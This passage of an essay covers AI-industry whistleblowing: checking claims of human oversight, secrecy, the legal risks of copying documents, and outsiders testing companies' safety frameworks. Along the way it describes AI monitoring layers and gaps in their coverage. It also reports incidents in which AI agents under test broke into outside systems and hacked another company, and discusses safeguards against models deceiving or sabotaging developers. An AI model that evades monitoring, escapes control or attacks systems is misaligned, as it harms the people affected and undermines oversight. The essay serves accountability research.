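Suppose the engineer looks up 40 high-risk actions and finds that three ran without review. Taken literally, Lowmoor's claim is false, since one exception contradicts "every". Lowmoor would probably reply that exceptions are rare, for example that people review 99% of actions and a technical fault accounts for the rest.

Statistics can test that reply. If people really reviewed 99% of actions, and the 40 were a random sample, the chance of finding three or more unreviewed actions would be about 0.75%. A result that unlikely is good reason to doubt the 99% figure. But the sample gives only a rough estimate of the true rate of unreviewed actions. Three in 40 is 7.5%, or 900 actions a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20%, or about 190 to 2,400 actions a day.

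The calculation depends on the sample being random, but an insider's sample rarely is, because she usually comes across actions when something has gone wrong with them. Suppose she took her 40 actions from customer complaints, and an unreviewed action is ten times as likely as a reviewed one to cause a complaint. Unreviewed actions would make up about 9% of the complaints even if they were only 1% of all actions. She would have about a 72% chance of finding three or more, so her result would be no evidence against Lowmoor's 99%.

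Timing can distort a sample too. All 40 actions might come from one night when the review tool was down for ten minutes. And if a hundred employees each checked 40 random actions at a company that reviewed 99% of all actions, there would be about an even chance that one or more of them found at least three unreviewed, and an employee who did would be the one to report it.

The three actions are still useful because they are real, dated exceptions that an authority can use to justify asking for the whole log. It could then draw its own random sample. If 30 out of 400 random actions were unreviewed, the true rate would almost certainly lie between about 5% and 11%, and Lowmoor could no longer blame the result on how the actions were picked. The engineer can help by writing down how she chose her 40, including any she looked at and left out.

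### Why the records are out of reach

Compartmentalisation means giving each employee access only to the information that her own work requires. Lowmoor's engineer can see what the agent does but can't open the reviewers' tool, so she can't rule out a second team. A reviewer can see her own queue but not the actions that never reached it. Comparing the agent's actions with the queue would take a few minutes, but perhaps neither woman knows that the other has the information she lacks.

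The evaluator METR (2026) applies such limits to its own staff, sorting information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when it will be evaluated or which developer built it, and they refer to it only by a codename. Under similar rules at Lowmoor, an engineer who heard that "Heron" had failed a safety test might not know whether Heron was the model whose reassuring system card came out last week. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers it studied knew the general scope of the wrongdoing, so such rules could silence people who would otherwise have come forward.

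Even where an employee could get the missing records, asking for them may expose her. Companies commonly log who opens sensitive files, and a manager who receives a request for access will want a reason. If the engineer has never needed the reviewers' log before, requesting or opening it could identify her as the source of a later anonymous complaint. Aside from any legal risk in taking documents, opening files outside her job could give Lowmoor a reason to discipline her. Access records can also help her case. If they show that the head of safety opened a chart of unreviewed actions on 2 March and approved the framework on 3 March, they are good evidence of what he knew.

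Some decisions leave almost no record. Lowmoor's head of operations might say in a meeting, "Just let the queue clear itself at weekends," without anyone writing it down. The engineer can testify about what she heard, and US federal courts generally admit an employee's statement about his own work as evidence against the employer. But if the head of operations denies saying it, the case may depend on which of them the jury believes. If someone then changed a setting, it helps that the system will often have recorded who did it and when. A note the engineer wrote the same evening would also be stronger evidence than her memory two years later.

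Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist because nobody looked for it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, since they might then have to disclose what they found. If Lowmoor has never studied how many actions its reviewers miss, the engineer has no study to point to, although the company would also find it harder to show that its statement was reasonable.

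Attorney-client privilege can keep other records from investigators. It protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and when lawyers speak to employees on a company's behalf, the privilege belongs to the company. In *Upjohn* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what ordinary employees tell those lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If Lowmoor's lawyers interview the reviewers about missed actions, the lawyers' notes will probably stay secret, but an investigator can still question the reviewers and demand the decision log.

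Attorney-client privilege can keep the most useful document in a case from a whistleblower. Harry Barko, who worked for the military contractor KBR, sued the company under the False Claims Act over contracts in Iraq and asked for the documents from its internal investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that they were privileged because getting legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation. The privilege doesn't cover communications meant to further a crime or fraud, and copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email doesn't make the email privileged. But an employee usually can't tell whether a particular document is privileged.

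Evidence can also be lost over time. If Lowmoor deletes its decision logs after 30 days, an engineer who waits for a second monthly update on her internal report will find the entries she complained about gone. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted documents for five years, but not the logs behind them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, for at least six months. A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but under the federal rules the harshest penalties apply only if it meant to deprive the other side of the information, so routine deletion may go largely unpunished. Faults that disable a safeguard can also stop the recording, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

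Splitting the work among contractors scatters the records. One firm might employ Lowmoor's reviewers, another train them and a third run the software that assigns their work. Each might know only whether it did its own part. The first firm's staff could truthfully say they reviewed everything in their queue, even if the third firm's software sent them only a quarter of the high-risk actions. An investigator may have to approach several companies, some of them abroad, and each may have promised its clients confidentiality.

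### When AI systems do the overseeing

The overseer is often another AI system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before any human response. The first uses probes that read a model's internal activity, and the next three are a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to IT Brief Australia, only interactions that appear problematic reach people, and OpenAI argues that this helps limit how much its staff need to read.

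Replacing a human reviewer with software removes a witness. A reviewer who had 14 seconds per action can describe under oath what she skipped, but when software clears an action by mistake, nobody may know. The evidence is then the monitoring model's version, its instructions, the score at which it raises an alarm, and the results of any tests of how much it misses. The company may replace all of these within weeks, and an investigator who arrives later can't repeat the decision unless the company has kept the old version.

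Oversight isn't false just because it uses AI. An automated monitor may well catch more problems than six tired people. But if Lowmoor quietly replaced its reviewers with an automated monitor, the sentence about a trained person would be untrue, even though customers might be safer. That would matter to a customer who had bought the service because a human could refuse.

Figures for automated monitoring are also easy to misread. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside its monitoring. In October, METR estimated that the monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic for GPT-5.5 and models of equal or greater power, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) explains that this lower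 estimate is for agents that use the models through a general programming interface. METR's figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was 99.2%. That figure is fairer to compare with OpenAI's, and the two differ by less than one percentage point, though they were made months apart. Someone who had seen only the lower estimate could, in good faith, have made a serious but mistaken accusation that OpenAI's statement was false.

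Companies can also miss things when they search their own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to find the tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and scanned about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. If a company with complete access can overlook a whole set of records, an employee with partial access can't safely treat her failure to find something as proof that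 it never happened.

### Models used only inside the company

Customers sometimes notice when a public product misbehaves, but nobody outside the company can notice a problem with a model that only its staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the missing sources of information, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Yet internal models often have fewer safeguards and more power. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs for other models.

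Much of what someone would need to check a claim about oversight is not public. Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer about models doing sensitive internal work. They ask how long the models run without human steering, whether seconds or days, what safeguards apply and how the company has tried to defeat them, and who has access. They also ask what share of changes to the system that trains new models a human expert reviews, and by what method. Lowmoor's engineer was trying to work out this kind of figure from a staff rota. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies which of these details a company must disclose.

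Regulators receive more information than the public, but not enough to check companies' claims about oversight. Large developers send California reports on internal use of their models, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper point out that these reports are summaries rather than test data, methods or raw incident logs, and that the law provides no independent way to verify them. A false summary would still break SB 53's ban on false statements, but officials would have no way to tell that it was false. In the EU, a company must produce detailed model reports when it puts a model on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper found that regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

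A statement about an internal model can also go out of date as the model changes. A company might assess a model in January, then give it new tools and train it further on the company's code every day in February. By March, the assessment may describe a different system. Under SB 53, the company sets the criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, and the law doesn't define the "extensive" internal use that calls for a review of the safeguards. An employee could be quite sure that the assessment no longer fits the model but be unable to say when it became misleading.

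Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may find a report on internal models hard to verify, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because published documents leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. That argument works only if somebody discovers the false claim, and for internal models this will usually be the company itself or one of its employees. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists, among the lapses in Anthropic's August report, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The public knows about this case because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

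Kwon and Casper note that an employee can fill this gap only if she recognises the problem, understands why it matters to a regulator and accepts the risk to her career. The second step is easy to underestimate, because an engineer who sees an agent working all night without supervision may think of it as a convenience. To see why it matters, she would have to know that the company's framework promised supervision, and perhaps that the summary the company sent to the state that quarter described close human supervision.

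### Which restrictions does security justify?

The risk of theft is a strong reason to let very few people access a model's weights, and to record it when they do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and may be able to train away its refusals. A foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or impersonate any employee with access. This risk has little bearing on the decision log, because a list of approval times can't be used to rebuild a model.

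The risk of espionage and sabotage also justifies some secrecy about how monitoring works. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch specific violations. Describing alignment practices rarely exposes a weakness, but details of safeguards could help an intruder or a misaligned model avoid detection. Lowmoor can reasonably hide the rules that trigger an alarm. It could even argue for hiding the hours when its reviewers are busiest, because an attacker might choose them. Neither argument applies to a confidential report to the Attorney General, and a single figure for the share of actions that people reviewed last quarter would help an attacker very little.

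User privacy is a good reason to keep employees out of customers' conversations and files, and to delete that data quickly. But most of what an investigator needs from the decision log isn't private. Lowmoor could remove the content of each action and keep the times, the outcome and a number identifying the reviewer. At a kilobyte per action, this would take up about four gigabytes a year, so storage costs don't justify deleting it after a month.

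The same separation works for dangerous information. The questions and answers in a test of weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon, and most employees do not need to read them. The number of times Lowmoor ran the test, the dates and the scores would not help anyone build one, so if the company restricts those too, it is protecting its own account of the results.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge because it can cover almost anything. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, observed that many algorithms are hard to scrutinize because they are proprietary. Secrecy can also affect a safety statement, as it did with one of Anthropic's estimates. In its public report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*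 (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company did exceed two overall.

The public sentence is hard to call false because it matches the private central estimate, but it leaves out doubt that mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on both versions and other private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Precise data on the pace of research could help competitors plan, but it is much less clear how they would benefit from learning that Anthropic was unsure. An employee who could read only the public version would have had no reason to question it.

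More access wouldn't always produce a clear answer. In its wider assessment of Anthropic's research that autumn, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to put it together. But METR was assessing how fast a whole company was progressing. Whether a person approved an action before it ran is a far simpler question, so secrecy about it is harder to defend.

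Fear of embarrassment is a motive for secrecy that is unrelated to security. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards, and that confidential reporting can protect them from bad publicity but not from a regulator's disapproval. Reporting a false safety claim is meant to bring about that disapproval.

A company can also protect its secrets without withholding evidence from its own safety staff. Stix and colleagues proposed tiered access to internal models, and sharing information about the models' capabilities, tests and safeguards with cleared employees and government agencies. If Lowmoor gave a few cleared engineers a copy of the decision log with the customers' data removed, one of them could find out in an afternoon whether the second review team existed.

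## May an employee copy or pass on confidential documents?

The law can fully protect Lowmoor's engineer for reporting that nobody reviews some of the agent's high-risk actions, but she could still be sued over the log she copied to prove it. Whistleblower laws mainly protect the report, while contract, privacy, trade-secret and computer-crime laws govern how she got the evidence and apply even if her report was right. Mary Cafasso faced such a claim after copying files from her employer, the defence contractor General Dynamics. According to the National Law Review's *In Ninth Circuit, Whistleblowers Not Exempt From Confidentiality Agreements* (2011), the trial judge said she had confused protection for lawfully reporting fraud with immunity for "wrongful acts made in the course of looking for evidence of fraud".

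The engineer might do four things. She can describe from memory what she saw on her dashboard. She can keep a document Lowmoor sent her for her work. She can search shared folders for documents her work doesn't require. Or she can open something Lowmoor meant to keep from her, for example by using a reviewer's password. Describing what she saw is usually the safest of these, and using the password is usually the most dangerous. But confidentiality agreements usually cover what employees know as well as the documents they hold, so even a report from memory can breach the agreement unless another rule overrides it.

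### Rules that override secrecy agreements

American courts generally enforce confidentiality agreements, though they sometimes refuse when enforcement would harm an important public interest. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might not enforce it, because she has to decide whether to disclose before a court rules. A few statutes and regulations reduce that uncertainty.

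SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule without silencing anybody. In 2015 KBR, the contractor that Harry Barko sued, paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them for discussing their interviews without its lawyers' permission, although the SEC knew of no one who had kept quiet as a result. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over agreements in which departing employees gave up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards.

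The rule covers only communications with the SEC, and it has an exception for some confidential information from lawyers' work for clients. The agency has also become less interested in enforcing the rule, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). An employee can still rely on it in her defence if the company sues her for talking to the SEC.

SB 53 applies the same idea to frontier AI. The text on FindLaw prohibits a frontier developer from making or enforcing a policy or contract that stops covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the recipients it names. It also prohibits contracts that stop these employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5. Other employees can rely on section 1102.5, which prohibits employers from adopting rules or policies that prevent the reports it protects. Both sections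 protect disclosing "information" and don't mention documents. A court could easily decide that a log is information, but that wouldn't settle whether the employee was allowed to take it.

Some of what a whistleblower knows may also be a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and whose owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Lowmoor's rules for deciding which actions need review might qualify. Wrongfully revealing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The whistleblower may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public.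 If she sues for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar conditions.

These conditions exclude many people and purposes. A journalist is neither an official nor an attorney, and an adviser at a support organisation qualifies only if she is a lawyer. The European AI Office isn't a US federal, state or local authority, so the immunity probably doesn't cover a trade secret sent there. It probably doesn't cover a trade secret in a report about a danger that breaks no law either. If such a danger is catastrophic, SB 53 protects covered employees from retaliation for reporting it, but section 1833(b) doesn't protect them from a trade-secret claim if the report reveals a trade secret.

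The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law, so it doesn't rule out a claim for breach of contract. It expressly doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material. An employee may have to prove that she meets the conditions. When the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus in 2016 for carrying boxes of company documents out of its offices, he replied that he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. The federal court refused to dismiss the case because it couldn't yet tell what was in the documents or how he meant to use them.

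Employers must mention the immunity in agreements that cover confidential information with employees and contractors. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secret law from a person it failed to notify.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Secrecy agreements became a public issue in AI in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the promise covered even criticism based entirely on public facts. A former safety researcher could have broken it without revealing confidential information, for example by telling a newspaper that OpenAI's published safety commitments were weak.

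Equity can be most of what an AI researcher owns. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement and said the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the story appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI promised to remove the terms from future agreements and told most former employees it wouldn't hold them to the old terms.

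The threat to take away equity could deter employees from speaking even though OpenAI never carried it out, because an employee deciding whether to speak couldn't know that it never would. The agreement also forbade her to tell anyone that it existed.

The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC that July went beyond the non-disparagement terms, alleging that OpenAI's agreements also made employees give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Rule 21F-17 clearly covers those allegations if the information concerns securities violations. OpenAI denied having tried to bar such disclosures.

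Some former employees have since criticised OpenAI in public. In April 2025 twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The brief opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. A few might have spoken anyway, but under the original terms all those who had signed would have risked their equity by doing so.

SB 53 wouldn't have prevented most of this, because it doesn't protect public criticism. Whether a former employee can publicly criticise a company's safety record still depends largely on what she signed and whether the company enforces it.

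### How courts have judged copying

Kathy Niswander, a claims manager at the Cincinnati Insurance Company, had joined a lawsuit alleging that the company discriminated against women. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She sent relevant papers, but also confidential claim files containing policyholders' personal information. The files contained no evidence of discrimination. PLANSPONSOR's *Court Upholds Termination after Privacy Violation During Discrimination Litigation* reports that she wanted them to jog her memory of incidents in which her employer had retaliated against her. When her lawyers handed the files over as evidence, the company recognised them and dismissed her.

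In 2008 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for the company. Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case Involving an Employee's Disclosure* (2008) lists six factors the court weighed:

- how the employee obtained the documents;
- to whom she gave them;
- what they contained, including their relevance to her claim and the need to keep them confidential;
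- why she handed them over;
- what the employer's privacy policy covered;
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Only the first two arguably favoured Niswander. Giving documents to a lawyer is safer than giving them to almost anyone else, but that didn't outweigh her sending files that were irrelevant to the case. If she needed reminders, a list of dates would have worked as well.

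Joyce Quinlan took many more documents and won her case. She was a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company, and believed it had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. She searched files she could open as part of her job and gave her lawyers more than 1,800 pages, some with colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers. Later she gave them the man's performance evaluation, and a lawyer used it while questioning him under oath. The company dismissed her and accused her of theft.

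In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court restored a jury verdict for the employee, Quinlan. The judgment was worth more than $10.6 million, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *New Jersey Supreme Court Answers a Document Dilemma*. The majority held that Curtiss-Wright could have dismissed her for taking documents, but not for using them in her claim. A dissenting judge called this a "hair-splitting distinction", as Fisher Phillips' *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets* reports. The criticism is fair, since an employer often discovers that documents were taken only because the employee uses them, and can then say it dismissed the employee for the taking. A jury has to decide which was the real reason.

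Winning a case like Quinlan's doesn't protect anyone from prosecution. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk at a New Jersey school board, was suing the board over her pay and treatment at work when her lawyer produced 367 confidential student records. Prosecutors alleged that 69 were the board's only file copies. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court let charges of theft and official misconduct go ahead, though Saavedra could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to take the records. The majority noted that she could have requested evidence through her lawsuit and, before suing, could have asked a judge to order the board to preserve it.

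Cafasso's case matters more for most AI companies because it came before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. When she learned that General Dynamics was eliminating her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, planning to bring a case under the False Claims Act. The files included privileged legal communications, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order. In 2011 the court upheld the ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. It reasoned that an exception broad enough to cover her copying would let any employee escape such an agreement by filing a fraud suit later. But it accepted that an exception might be justified "in particular instances for particular documents".

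Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the Californian bank BofI, later tested that exception. He copied documents and reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators. BofI sued him over the documents after he filed his own case. In 2017 a federal judge, Cynthia Bashant, considered his disclosures to each recipient separately. The bank couldn't hold him liable for reasonably reporting possible violations to the SEC. Leaking to the press would not be protected, according to Money Laundering News' *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017), but Erhart denied doing so.

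The National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud* quotes two reasons Bashant gave for sometimes protecting the copying itself. Whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations, and a copy reduces the risk that someone will destroy the evidence before an investigation starts. She added that an employee might still be liable for a "vast and indiscriminate" taking. Erhart had also emailed material to his mother and used his girlfriend's computer to download documents. Outten & Golden's *Erhart v. Botfl Holding, Inc* (2017) reports that Bashant left it to a jury to decide whether this had been reasonably necessary.

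In 2022 the jury found for Erhart and rejected all six of the bank's claims against him, according to the press release *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022). The Ninth Circuit upheld the $1.5 million award in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal that October, ten years after Erhart sued.

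The bank's chief executive, whose personal information was in some of the documents, had meanwhile sued Erhart separately. Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024) reports that a jury awarded the executive $1,502 for invasion of privacy, receiving stolen property and unauthorised access to computer data. The trial court then ordered Erhart to pay more than $1.3 million in legal fees. A California appeals court overturned the judgment in 2023 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

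Relevance seems to have mattered more than quantity in these cases. Quinlan copied more than 1,800 pages and won largely because of one evaluation that bore directly on her claim, while Niswander lost over files unrelated to her claim. Copying a large quantity mainly counts against an employee because it suggests she didn't choose what to take. It also matters how she got access and who received the documents, since lawyers and regulators are much safer recipients than newspapers. But the cases arose under different laws, and none of them concerned a report about public safety. The Daily Journal's *What Confidential Documents May a Whistleblower Take* calls the federal rules "murky at best", and an employee can't be sure in advance whether a court will approve of what she took.

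Copying can also reduce what a wrongly dismissed employee recovers. Christine McKennon, a secretary at a Nashville newspaper company, copied financial documents because she feared that her employer would dismiss her for her age. The company learned of the copying only after dismissing her. The Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the copying didn't defeat her discrimination claim. But an employer generally doesn't have to take back someone it would have dismissed for such copying, and it owes her lost pay only up to the date it found out. In California, Lowmoor could try to defeat the engineer's whole claim under section 1102.5 by proving that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone.

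### The case against broad protection

Curtiss-Wright argued that protecting Quinlan would encourage employees to "rummage through employers' files" for something to shield them from dismissal. AI companies have a stronger version of this argument. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could steal a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. Public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce those capabilities. Confidential documents may also contain user data. If Lowmoor's agent works on a hospital's computers, for example, its log may include patients' details, and the patients have no say in who copies it.

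The courts have largely accepted that the danger is real, so they protect only some copying. The *Quinlan* majority told employers that they could still discipline staff for taking documents, and warned employees that "the risk of self-help is high". Bashant's test protects only copying that was reasonably necessary, so it is unlikely to cover model weights or patients' records in a dispute about whether a person approved an action.

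Employers can also reply, as the *Saavedra* majority did, that an employee should get documents through the courts. That is reasonable for an employee who is already suing, but less convincing for an engineer who wants to alert an authority without suing and knows that Lowmoor deletes its decision logs after 30 days. Her lawyer could demand that the company keep the logs, but Lowmoor would then know that a complaint was coming.

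### Files that an employee wasn't meant to open

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

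An engineer who searches a shared drive that is open to her therefore probably doesn't commit this federal crime, even if she is looking for evidence against Lowmoor. If she uses a reviewer's password to enter the decision log, she probably does. The answer is less clear if the log has no technical barrier but a written policy bars engineers from it, because the Court did not decide whether a policy alone can make files off limits.

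*Van Buren* doesn't prevent Lowmoor from disciplining her or suing her for breach of contract. California's own computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader and also forbids knowingly accessing data and then taking, copying or using it without permission. The Ninth Circuit held in 2015 that someone with a valid password can violate it. The section exempts acts reasonably necessary for an employee's work, which would normally cover reading a log to fix a fault but might not cover sending it home.

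The EU gives clearer protection. Under Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive, a person who makes a protected report isn't liable for how she acquired the information unless acquiring it was a crime in itself. The directive's preamble says this covers copying documents that she could lawfully read and removing them from the premises, even if her contract forbids it. It can also cover opening files that she doesn't normally use, or reading a colleague's emails, where the only issue is civil or employment liability. (Access to an executive's email is also in dispute in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, though in the United States.)

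Article 21 also overrides duties of secrecy if the whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Each country's criminal law still governs hacking and trespass. Since some countries may treat reading another person's email as a crime, the protection could be narrower in practice than the preamble suggests.

### Four items at Lowmoor

Suppose the engineer works in California and wants to show the state Attorney General that Lowmoor's reviewers can't be checking every high-risk action.

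The staffing roster is the easiest case if Lowmoor emails it to her team every Monday. She received it properly, it is directly relevant, and it contains few secrets beyond her colleagues' names and hours. But she may not need to keep it. She could write down that the roster of 3 March listed six reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and the Attorney General would know what to ask for without a copy leaving the company.

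An extract from the agent's action log is harder to judge. If she can open that log for her work and copies only the entries for the three actions that ran without review, she can explain why she chose each one. Her position would be stronger still if she left out the customers' content and gave the extract only to her lawyer or the Attorney General. A month of the full log would hold about 360,000 high-risk actions, along with whatever customers had on their systems. It would be better evidence than three entries, but copying it would look much more like Cafasso's eleven gigabytes.

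Whether she can justify keeping a colleague's message depends mostly on how she got it. If a reviewer wrote to her, "We just let the queue clear itself at weekends," she was the intended recipient and the message is highly relevant. If she found the same sentence by searching the reviewer's mailbox, she would have to justify opening the mailbox as well as keeping the message. A message that contains advice from Lowmoor's lawyers may be privileged, so she should raise that with her own lawyer before passing it on. She can write down what a manager said in a private meeting, but secretly recording it would generally be a crime in California, where everyone in a confidential conversation has to agree to a recording.

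She has no good reason to copy the model's weights, since they can't show whether a person approved an action at 14:02. The trade-secret immunity might technically cover giving them to an official in confidence, but she would first have to get them out of the company, and the immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access. Investigators can identify which model was running by its version number, and if they need to test it, they can seek access on Lowmoor's own secured computers.

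## What can outsiders establish without access?

A person who has never worked at Lowmoor can't copy its decision log, but she usually isn't bound by a confidentiality agreement. She can read what the company publishes, test the products it sells, or ask it for internal access.

### Comparing published documents

The easiest method is to compare a company's promises with its own account of what it did. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework requires at that level to guard against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group called this a violation of SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes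 watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The disputed terms are in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes risks in one column and lists their safeguards in the next. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risk column describes the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

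OpenAI says the safeguards are needed only when a model has both capabilities. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading of the wording is stronger, because someone checking which safeguards are compulsory will look in the column that lists them. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it. The requirement also depends on how OpenAI uses the model internally, so the public release did not in itself breach it. The system card confirms that OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, but doesn't give the number of staff or projects involved.

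If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's own statements are strong evidence that they were missing. The company was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and it wrote that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

The published evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks, but a US government testing centre found it still producing new results after tens of hours. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI was also less cautious on autonomy than on cybersecurity, where it applied the High label because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. Outsiders can point out this inconsistency,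 but they can't read what the experts wrote to each other before the release.

There is also some doubt about which document the law enforces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it, and not the Preparedness Framework, is the company's framework under California law. If the Frontier Governance Framework already applied in February, breaking the Preparedness Framework would not automatically have violated SB 53's duty to follow the company's framework. A false claim to have followed the Preparedness Framework could still violate the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

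The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked another company. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Neither the office's reply nor the lawsuit establishes whether OpenAI broke its framework in February.

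The attack gave the Midas Project a stronger argument about OpenAI's newer models. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). But the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability five months earlier.

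Several experts told Nolan that the newer models seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the framework, but acknowledged a possible loophole. One definition of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and neither Nolan nor the experts could make it answer.

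### Measuring behaviour

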